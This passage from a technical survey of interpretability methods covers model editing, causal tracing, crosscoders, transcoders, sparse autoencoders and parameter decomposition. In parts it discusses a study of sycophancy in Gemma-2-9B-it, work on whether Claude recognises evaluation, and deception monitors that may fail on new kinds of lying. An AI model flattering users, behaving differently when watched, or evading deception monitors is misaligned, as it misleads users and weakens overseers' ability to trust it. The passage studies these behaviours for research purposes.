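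$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to keep other memories intact. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. On 7,500 false facts, ROME scored 89.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines success, generalisation to other wordings, and leaving similar subjects alone. The next best method scored 66.9. Edits generalised best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had pointed. A follow-up method called MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), also used tracing to choose layers but spread each edit over several of them.

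### The best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and MEMIT could change facts by editing layers 4 to 9.

Meng and colleagues had compared the average tracing effect with the average success of edits. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing an individual fact does not help predict where to edit it, so Hase and colleagues compared the two measures fact by fact. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, and compared this with how much of the old answer's probability tracing restored at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other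 layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. Much of the 94.7% presumably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the finding doesn't depend on ROME's high scores. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, always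 editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

Edits also succeed outside the traced location, so a successful edit isn't evidence for that location. Hase and colleagues' tentative explanation was that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit in one layer can override what the model adds in others. They still thought tracing helps with the separate question of where the model carries information during a run, and they accepted that it had helped to reveal the importance of the subject's last token.

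### Locating before editing, since 2023

Tracing remains part of the standard account of model editing. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes it as the step that identifies the layer and token to edit, or "motivates a fixed choice" of them. A fixed choice is easier to defend after Hase and colleagues' result, because some layers do work better than others on average. But a layer number can then remain as a software setting after researchers have stopped checking the location of each fact.

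In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. They used a popular editing library's default, layer 17, although a trace pointed to layer 7. The edit worked at both layers. After the edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the model's leading candidate by layer 24, whereas the first sign of South Africa in the unedited model appeared at layer 39. The edit had changed the answer without reproducing how the model normally reaches it.

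Benz and colleagues also found that the layer to which they traced a fact depended on the prompt's wording. They traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. These are only a few hand-picked examples from an old model, but they weaken the claim that the fact is stored in layer 16.

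Results were mixed for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with two other ways of locating facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The three methods largely agreed (rank correlations of 0.90 or more). Tracing also matched the best layers for editing in LLaDA (0.98), but only weakly in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. The match in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it comes from comparing curves across layers instead of individual facts.

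The focus on facts in editing research may have encouraged researchers to think in terms of locations. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts because they are convenient, with a subject, a relation, an object and established measures of success. It is unclear whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern. If they don't, the bias came from the choice of task, and different layer names would not have prevented it.

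### When other parts compensate

Ablation is a less reliable guide to location if the rest of the model can adapt, as GPT-2 small does when its backup heads take over from missing name movers. Because of this hydra effect, ablation measures

$$\text{observed damage}=\text{normal contribution}-\text{compensation}$$

and a component that normally does the whole job can score close to zero. The heads that compensate, on the other hand, may have done little before the damage, so finding them reveals where the model can do the job and not where it usually does. Compensation could also distort comparisons between layers. A component near the end of the model has few layers after it that could make up for its loss, so it may look more important than an equally important component near the start.

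Restoring an activation in a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, has the opposite weakness. The results for two components, A and B, depend on how they work together:

| Relation between A and B | Ablate A alone | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | Full recovery |
| Both are necessary | Failure | No recovery |

A researcher who only ablates components will miss those that can replace each other, while one who only restores them will miss components that only work together. In both cases, the resulting grid of layers and token positions could put the mechanism in the wrong place.

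Ablating heads in pairs helps, but the results can still be ambiguous. In *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model. Removing L22H9 and L22H3 together did far more damage than removing either alone, which they attribute to complementary computations. In other pairs, removing the second head added little damage, which they attribute to compensation. Judging by their table, the two explanations could be reversed. If two heads can replace each other, removing either alone should do little damage and removing both should do a lot, whereas if both are necessary, removing one should do about as much damage as removing both.

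### One feature in several layers

A mechanism can also occupy several layers without any damage to the model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, point out that neighbouring layers can behave almost like parallel branches. Leaving out attention and normalisation, two MLPs in a row compute

$$x+m_1(x)+m_2\big(x+m_1(x)\big)\;\approx\;x+m_1(x)+m_2(x)$$

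if the second makes little use of what the first has added. The right side is what a single MLP containing all the neurons of both would compute. A model with more layers than a computation has steps could therefore spread one step over several layers, and no single column of the grid would contain it.

This would help explain why ROME works in so many layers. But the evidence that layers are interchangeable is mixed. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture partly on a finding that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both findings could be right if neighbouring layers are much more alike than distant ones.

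Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention features shared between distant layers. They chose layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these contained the clearest induction heads. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features (L0) as the two separate ones combined.

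If every feature had a counterpart in the other layer, we would expect a joint autoencoder to count half as many active features as separate ones. For example, if a token activates the same 20 features in layers 4 and 10, separate autoencoders count 40 and a joint one counts 20. Jermyn and colleagues considered the result significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. The experiment doesn't show that the two layers compute something together, though. Heads calculate their value vectors from the residual stream, so a property that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 would appear in both. Two layers chosen for their induction heads may also have more in common than most pairs.

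Lindsey and colleagues extended the idea to every layer with a crosscoder. It adds up evidence from the streams $a^l$ of all the layers to get a single list of features,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l}W^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^{l}+b\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds each layer's stream from that list with a separate decoder. The same feature can therefore point in a different direction in each layer. What makes it one feature is that it is active on the same pieces of text.

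On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder described the whole model's activity with far fewer active features than 18 separate autoencoders, although it took about twice as much computation to reach the same training loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually enough to remain substantial across most of the model. Their directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance but still drifted a lot, which suggests that the model doesn't simply pass them along unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues noted that the gradual build-up could mean that several layers compute a feature jointly, or that one layer produces it and the next amplifies it.

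Later work cast doubt on how much crosscoder features really combine information from different layers. Lindsey and colleagues had measured a feature's spread by the size of its decoder in each layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, instead hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured how much the feature's activity changed. If $d_l$ is the change from hiding layer $l$, their measure of spread is

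$$\frac{\sum_l d_l}{\max_l d_l}$$

which is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight layers in their experiments. Decoder sizes gave a spread above 7, but hiding layers gave only about 2.

Demou and colleagues redesigned the crosscoder so that features share patterns across layers, and randomly hid layers during training. These changes roughly doubled the features' spread across layers and reduced reconstruction error by 25–50%, and a language model rated many more of the features as coherent. But hiding layers rewards features that don't depend on any single layer, so the training method partly determines how distributed the features look. A low spread doesn't prove that the model's own features are local, because when a property persists through eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it from one and ignore the other seven.

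### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can merge

A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained them to imitate all the MLPs in a model. Each feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $l$ is

$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f^{\,l'}$$

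where $f^{\,l'}$ holds the features that take their input at layer $l'$. The researcher can substitute the transcoder for the MLPs and draw a graph of which features affect which others on a given prompt. The largest version for an 18-layer model had ten million features. With it in place of the MLPs, the model chose the same next token as before in about half of the test prompts.

Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in layer 1. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended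 the method.

The cross-layer graph may omit steps that matter. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. This exchange was not visible in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works that way, the shorter explanation misrepresents it. They also tested whether changing a feature had the same effects in the replacement model as in the original. The effects matched fairly well one layer later but much less well over many layers.

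The training objective may encourage a cross-layer transcoder to leave out steps of a computation. Suppose a model's first layer works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. If the inputs are yes-or-no values, the answer is yes for four of the 16 possible combinations. A cross-layer transcoder could give each of those four its own feature in the first layer and have it produce the second layer's output directly. The transcoder would get every answer right, but its explanation would omit the second step.

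This shortcut incurs a relatively small penalty because the penalty on active features depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoders. A feature that contributes equally to nine layers has a combined length $\sqrt 9=3$ times that of a feature that contributes to one, whereas nine separate features would incur about nine times the penalty of one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, demonstrates such merging in a toy model built from logical operations, where the correct circuit was known. It also reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models. Nobody knows the correct circuits in those models, so the per-layer version could be the mistaken one.

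Researchers could distinguish the two cases by blocking what the first layer passes to the second. Most of the behaviour should remain if the layers add to the same feature in parallel, but it should fail if the second layer depends on the first layer's result. A tool can therefore misdescribe a mechanism by ignoring layer boundaries or by following them too strictly.

The graphs also take attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that older work on induction heads explained this case better.

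### Compact in the stream, spread over the heads

The unit a researcher uses can affect whether a behaviour counts as localized. Jain and colleagues wrote 948 situations that put social pressure on Gemma-2-9B-it. They ran each with a neutral prompt and with three prompts describing personas who agree for different reasons: to keep harmony, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict. They then subtracted the activations of the neutral run from those of each persona run to get a vector for that persona's effect.

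They then looked for a few directions in the residual stream that captured each effect. Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run tested whether they were enough to produce the behaviour, and removing directions from a sycophantic run tested whether they were necessary. Separately, they ablated the 96 heads in six of the model's layers:

| Motive | Share of the behaviour recovered by adding eight directions | Damage from removing directions in layer 22 (1 = zeroing the whole layer) | Heads that mattered selectively |
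|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0.86 | 0.063 | 26 |
| Approval | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.40 | 0.012 | 0 |

Approval-seeking was the most compact of the three in the residual stream but had no dedicated head. A researcher searching for directions would call it highly localized, while one searching for heads would call it distributed. Both could be right, because many heads can contribute to the same direction. Even the 26 heads for harmony did only a small part of the computation, since ablating the most important of them together accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect.

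This kind of sycophancy also has at least three possible locations among the layers, depending on whether the researcher wants to detect it, disrupt it or see it in the output. The three motives were easiest to tell apart in layer 18, but removing their directions there had little effect. The same intervention did about 80 times as much damage in layer 22 for harmony and layer 26 for conflict avoidance. The predicted words didn't begin to differ until about layer 23.

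This is one study of one model, and a dedicated head could exist in a layer that Jain and colleagues didn't test. Ablating one head at a time could also have missed heads that compensate for one another. The separation in the stream might partly reflect the different persona prompts. A simple classifier still identified the motives with 96.7% accuracy when only the situation implied them, although Jain and colleagues accept that it may have detected differences in how the situations were worded.

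### What patching can establish about location

Patching the stream gives strong evidence for some claims about location, because everything a model does after a given layer depends on the streams at that layer. If patching one position fully restores the answer, that position holds enough information to produce it. In the name task, these patches show at which layers the useful information moves to the final "to", but not how many heads move it or whether copies exist elsewhere.

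Claims about token positions often have firmer support than claims about layers, because only attention can move information between positions, while every layer adds to the same residual stream. The finding that the subject's last token plays a special role has held up better than claims that tie a fact to a particular layer. For layers, it is safer to report a range and name the intervention, as in "restoring the MLP outputs around layer 15 recovers part of the answer". Hase and colleagues restored five adjacent layers at a time by default, so even a single cell in a layer-by-token grid of their results covers several layers.

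Someone who wants to edit a model can measure which layers work without knowing where the model stores facts. ROME's average score of 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J is good evidence that layer 6 is a useful place to edit, even if the model stores the original fact elsewhere.

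## Units learned from the model instead of read off its design

Layer numbers and head addresses come from a model's design, so training doesn't change them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, transcoders and several newer methods to look for units in the trained model instead. If the standard names have led researchers to look in the wrong places, units found this way might avoid the problem. So far, these methods have let researchers study units that aren't confined to a single head or neuron. But the new units depend on the researcher's choices, and most are still labeled partly by their location in the model's design.

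### How many features are there?

Early users of sparse autoencoders conjectured that a large enough one would find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

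Eight autoencoders trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They all averaged about 35 to 44 active features per vector, but the largest made less than half the error of the smallest.

Earlier work had shown that features can split as an autoencoder grows. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders only divide the same features more finely or also find new ones. They copied features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured how the error changed. A drop meant the added feature supplied missing information, while a rise meant the smaller autoencoder already had that information and the combination counted it twice.

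In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the autoencoder with 768. Each of the next three doublings in size also produced new features, so the smaller autoencoders' lists of features were all incomplete.

Larger autoencoders also merge features, and the training objective encourages this. Suppose a model has six features, three colours and three shapes, whose directions all have length one and lie at right angles. An autoencoder with the same six features describes a blue square as blue plus square, each with an activity of 1. One with nine features could have a separate feature for each combination. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between the other two, and an activity of $\sqrt2$ along it rebuilds exactly the same vector. The penalties on activity are

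$$\lambda(1+1)=2\lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda\sqrt2\approx1.41\lambda$$

respectively. The second description is cheaper, although the model has only six features.

Leask and colleagues looked for compounds like this in GPT-2 small by training an autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a much larger one. The smaller autoencoder represented each direction with about four of its own features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

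However, the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest could be noise, or it could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment is good evidence that many features in large autoencoders share parts, but weaker evidence that the features consist entirely of those parts.

Two researchers could therefore describe the same vector differently without either being wrong, because one trained a wider autoencoder. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual features also vary between training runs, while the subspaces they occupy (the sets of vectors that a group of features can combine to form) tend to recur. They conclude that researchers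 should treat any choice of unit as a hypothesis and compare it with coarser and finer ones before building an explanation on it.

Attention heads are easier to refer to than features learned by an autoencoder. Anyone who has GPT-2 small has the same head L9H9, but two laboratories that want to discuss feature 20,000 need the same autoencoder as well as the same model.

### Sorting features by hand

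Even a fixed list of features needs a lot of sorting before people can use it. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder often contains several features for what a person would call one idea, so researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", researchers at Anthropic made groups for Texas, capitals and saying the name of a capital. They concluded that the model first computes "Texas" and then "Austin".

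Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that this kind of work invites what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error, in which a researcher imposes categories on a system and then reads them back "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery". For example, someone who already thinks in terms of cities, states and capitals will naturally sort the features that way.

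But the Anthropic researchers also changed the activity of these groups and checked the effect on the output. A group that has the predicted effect can't be a pure invention. The test is less informative about where the group should end, because a slightly larger or smaller one would probably pass too. It also doesn't rule out an untried grouping that would work equally well.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

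Autoencoders and transcoders imitate a model's activations with an extra network, which may compute the same result differently from the model. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's own weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere applied it for the first time to a whole language model. They trained the model themselves, and it is smaller than GPT-2 small, with 67 million parameters and four layers of six attention heads each.

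The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. For an input vector $x$, it multiplies the vector $u_c$ by the number $v_c\cdot x$ and adds the result to the output. It therefore responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. The sum can have more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

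Any matrix has endless decompositions of this form. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one with four properties:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights. A remainder term holds whatever they miss, and training keeps it small.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
3. The other pieces can go, in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible. The limit to rank one helps, and so does an extra penalty on pieces that matter for many inputs, which discourages the method from packing unrelated jobs into one piece.

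To decide which pieces matter, they train a second network that gives every piece a score $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. They then run the model with each piece multiplied by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 1, the piece stays at full strength whatever $r$ is. If $g$ is 0, the piece can be fully on, fully off or anywhere between.

The third property is the most demanding, because nobody can try every combination of values for $r$. Bushnaq and colleagues choose some values at random and others adversarially, using an optimiser to search for those that most damage the model's output. Training then adjusts the pieces and the scores to reduce that damage.

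Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once isn't enough, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one piece raises the logit of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that used only this test would classify both as unimportant. The adversarial search would find that removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5, so the method would have to count both as important.

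The same requirement rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition would contain one piece for every text in the training data, and each piece would reproduce the model's output on that text and do nothing useful elsewhere. It would imitate the model perfectly with only the right piece switched on, but it would have no connection to how the model works, and the imitation would fail as soon as the other pieces were partly on.

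### What the decomposition found

The model has 24 weight matrices apart from its embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 mattered at any one token. When they ran the model on only the pieces the scoring network marked as important, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

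Their study of the prompt "The princess lost" shows how much the adversarial search changes the result. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Without the search, the smallest set they found that could produce this answer had only six pieces. One group carried information that the princess is female from one token to the next, and another detected the verb "lost" and favoured a pronoun. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the optimiser could switch the other pieces partly on, it fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand the search had 150 pieces and kept the probability at 0.443. The six-piece explanation is simple and probably true as far as it goes, but it leaves out the pieces that stop the model from predicting something else.

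The decomposition as a whole is only moderately robust, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, since an optimiser can exploit faint noise in parts of the model that have no real function, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

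Unlike the number of autoencoder features, the number of pieces in use stayed about the same when more were allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces allowed, and the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

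The pieces still varied between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with its nearest counterpart from another run, the average similarity was about 0.5 for the directions (1 would be identical, and untrained pieces scored 0.13). Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, but a fairer comparison is with transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output, as the pieces were, and these scored 0.44. Still, the method hasn't found a unique set of units, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally good decompositions instead of one correct answer.

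### Pieces that run through every head

In each layer of this model, the query matrices of the six heads form one large matrix, and the key matrices form another. A query piece therefore has a single direction $v_c$ in the residual stream but a separate slice of $u_c$ for each head. For head $h$, a query piece $c$ and a key piece $k$ together contribute

$$(v_c\cdot x_i)\;\Big[(u_c^{h})^{T}R_\tau\,u_k^{h}\Big]\;(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

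to the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$. $R_\tau$ is a rotation by which the model takes account of the distance $\tau$ between them. Only the factor in the square brackets depends on the head. The outer factors, which determine what kinds of token the pair responds to, are the same for all six.

In layer 1, most query and key pieces had weight in every head, and none lay entirely in one. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly call this "weak evidence" that the computations are spread over several heads, because a weight can be present without doing anything important. The method also favors shared pieces. Training penalizes the number of pieces that matter, regardless of how many heads each one spans. If six heads respond to the same direction, one shared piece therefore brings a smaller penalty than six separate ones.

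Their case studies provide better evidence. Head L1H1 looks like an ordinary previous token head because about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. One query piece, 1.attn.q:316, and one key piece, 1.attn.k:329, matter at nearly every token, and together they raise attention to nearby tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

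"Previous token head" is a reasonable name for L1H1, but it singles out the strongest member of a group of heads. The heads in the group seem to take different information from the tokens they attend to, perhaps because one head can't carry it all. The evidence for this is weak, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that a head can be a poor unit for explaining where a layer attends and still be useful for explaining what the layer copies.

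The same query piece works with a different key piece, 1.attn.k:119, to find punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". Most heads take part here too, but at different distances. L1H4 can attend to such a token far back in the text, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend to ones a few tokens away. A researcher who named each head separately would need several names for variations on one behaviour.

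Another query piece, 1.attn.q:308, is much closer to the traditional picture. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only if "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". One key piece responds to "it" and another mainly to "there". This mechanism is mostly in L1H3, with a smaller share in L1H5 and almost nothing in the other four heads. It is rather crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The method can therefore find a mechanism concentrated in one head, even though it tends to favor shared pieces.

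These results don't prove attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues use that term only for a layer that spreads computations across a smaller number of heads. Several heads can share a piece while each remains understandable alone. The case studies also come from a single layer of one small model.

The pieces have some practical use. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them all with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". A standard fine-tuning method did the same with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. They picked this task because the model happens to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so the result shows little more than that such edits are possible.

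### Directions inside one head

A simpler way to split a matrix has been available for more than a century. Singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$M=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{T}$$

but the vectors $u_k$ are all at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors $v_k$. The numbers $\sigma_k$ give the strength of each piece. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi apply this to the matrices of every attention head and MLP, after folding in the biases.

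The researchers then learn a setting between 0 and 1 for each piece. For MLPs and for what a head copies, a piece processes the normal prompt when its setting is 1 and a corrupted version when it is 0. For the part of a head that sets the attention pattern, the setting only scales the piece down. Training rewards settings that preserve the model's predictions while keeping as many of them as possible near zero. In the name task, a small share of the pieces was enough to come close to the model's normal behaviour, and the heads already known as name movers had some of the highest settings. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the researchers could control the choice by scaling single directions.

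Singular value decomposition solves the problem of uniqueness in principle. If all the singular values differ, a matrix has only one such decomposition, apart from the signs of the vectors, so two laboratories will always get the same pieces. But the method makes the directions perpendicular whatever the model has learned. Features in superposition overlap, so perpendicular directions can't match them all. The directions also depend only on the weights, not on which inputs the model receives in practice. Parameter decomposition gives up uniqueness partly to avoid these two limits.

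The method also starts from a single head or MLP, so it can show that a head contains several mechanisms, but it can't represent a mechanism shared across heads as one unit. In that respect, it follows the architecture's boundaries more strictly than parameter decomposition does.

### Products of roles and fillers

All these methods describe a vector or a matrix as a sum, and a plain sum doesn't record order. If a model represented a sentence by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues propose that networks distinguish such sentences by multiplying each word's vector, the filler, by a vector for its role in the sentence.

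Leaving out the verb, let cats be $(1,0)$ and dogs $(0,1)$, and let the subject role be $(1,0)$ and the object role $(0,1)$. Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives a small table, and adding the tables for the two nouns gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A plain sum of the fillers would be $(1,1)$ both times. In a real network the vectors are much longer, and a further linear step stretches and rotates the result, so nobody could see the pattern by looking at the numbers.

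McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a formula of this kind to a network's internal vectors. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still behaved normally. It mostly did, both in small networks that rearrange lists and in seven large language models. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the replacement worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as their subject still worked on such sentences.

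That last result is hard to explain if the model has a separate feature for every combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. With 10,000 words and ten roles, a model would need 100,000 such features, but only 10,010 vectors if it represented fillers and roles separately. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same model might still produce a list of combinations, for much the same reason it would list "blue square".

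However, the researcher supplies the fillers and roles here. Training finds the vectors, but a person first decides that the sentence has a subject and an object. A good fit shows that this scheme is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but another scheme might be too. McCoy and colleagues also chose domains such as logic and grammar, where scholars had worked out the structure long before. The roles would be less obvious in a passage about grief or in a joke.

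### What remains of the old names

Each of these units depends on an assumption, and most of them also respect some boundary in the model's design:

| Learned unit | Boundary it keeps | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | One place in the model, such as the residual stream at layer 8 | An activation is a sum of a few directions |
| Weight subcomponent | One matrix in one layer | Only a few rank-one pieces matter at any token |
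| Singular direction | One head, or one matrix of an MLP | Separate functions lie at right angles |
| Role–filler product | None, though the researcher chooses which vector to study | The researcher has the right list of roles and fillers |

The assumptions behind these methods can mislead researchers as much as a boundary in the model's design can. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 features that together form a circle for the names of the weekdays. An autoencoder can list only separate directions, so a researcher who reads the list without plotting the features together could easily miss the circle. The weak point of parameter decomposition is how it measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is and use rank and frequency of use as stand-ins.

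Researchers train an ordinary autoencoder at one hook point and label it with that hook point's name. To identify a feature, they have to give the model, the hook point, the autoencoder and the feature's number, so they still locate learned features partly by the older names for parts of the model. If a feature persists through six layers, it gets unrelated numbers in six autoencoders, and researchers have to recognize that these refer to the same feature. Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders exist partly to avoid this.

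Similarly, the name 1.attn.q:308 stands for piece 308 of the attention query matrix in layer 1. It no longer includes a head number, but it still gives the layer and the type of matrix because Bushnaq and colleagues confined each piece to one matrix. They did this because a piece that could spread over the whole model would take up as much memory as the model itself.

They also have a method for joining pieces from different matrices into larger units, one of which responds to opening angle brackets and includes pieces from layers 1 and 2. But they seldom used the larger units, because most pieces made sense alone. The method also looks only for pieces that matter at the same token, so it could fail to join the query and key pieces of an induction head, the best-known mechanism in the field. Those two pieces may never matter at the same token, since the query piece is active at the current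 token and the key piece at an earlier one.

A bare address such as 1.attn.q:308 doesn't describe what a piece does. The functional labels came from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote about eight words for each piece based on up to 30 examples. Its instructions also gave the layer and the type of matrix. This information might have biased the labels, for example toward simple patterns in early attention layers. Withholding the location and comparing the resulting labels would test this. Some labels were also incomplete. Two query pieces in layer 1 are mostly active just after the first token of a text, but their labels omitted this.

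### Explanations in plain English

Other tools translate a model's internal activity directly into text, without numbered units. In December 2025 Anthropic presented "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. By May 2026 it had also published work on "natural language autoencoders", which turn activity inside its Claude models into written descriptions.

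Such tools let a researcher look for an answer without deciding in advance whether it lies in a head, a feature or a product. The researcher still has to choose where in the model to take the activations from, and English has its own categories, so an inscription error is still possible. A fluent sentence may also be harder to check than a feature, which a researcher can at least test by removing its direction.

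In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his team had begun to base its work on tasks that are relevant to AI safety and that researchers can test on current models. One influence was Anthropic's interpretability work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being evaluated.

This shift makes the choice of unit less important for some purposes. Someone who builds a monitor for deception can measure how often it misses a lie and how often it raises a false alarm, and can compare monitors based on heads, features or text without knowing which units the model really uses. But a monitor tested only on known kinds of deception may fail on a new kind, and a correct account of the mechanism makes it much easier to predict when it will fail.

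## What changes when the same behaviour is studied in different units

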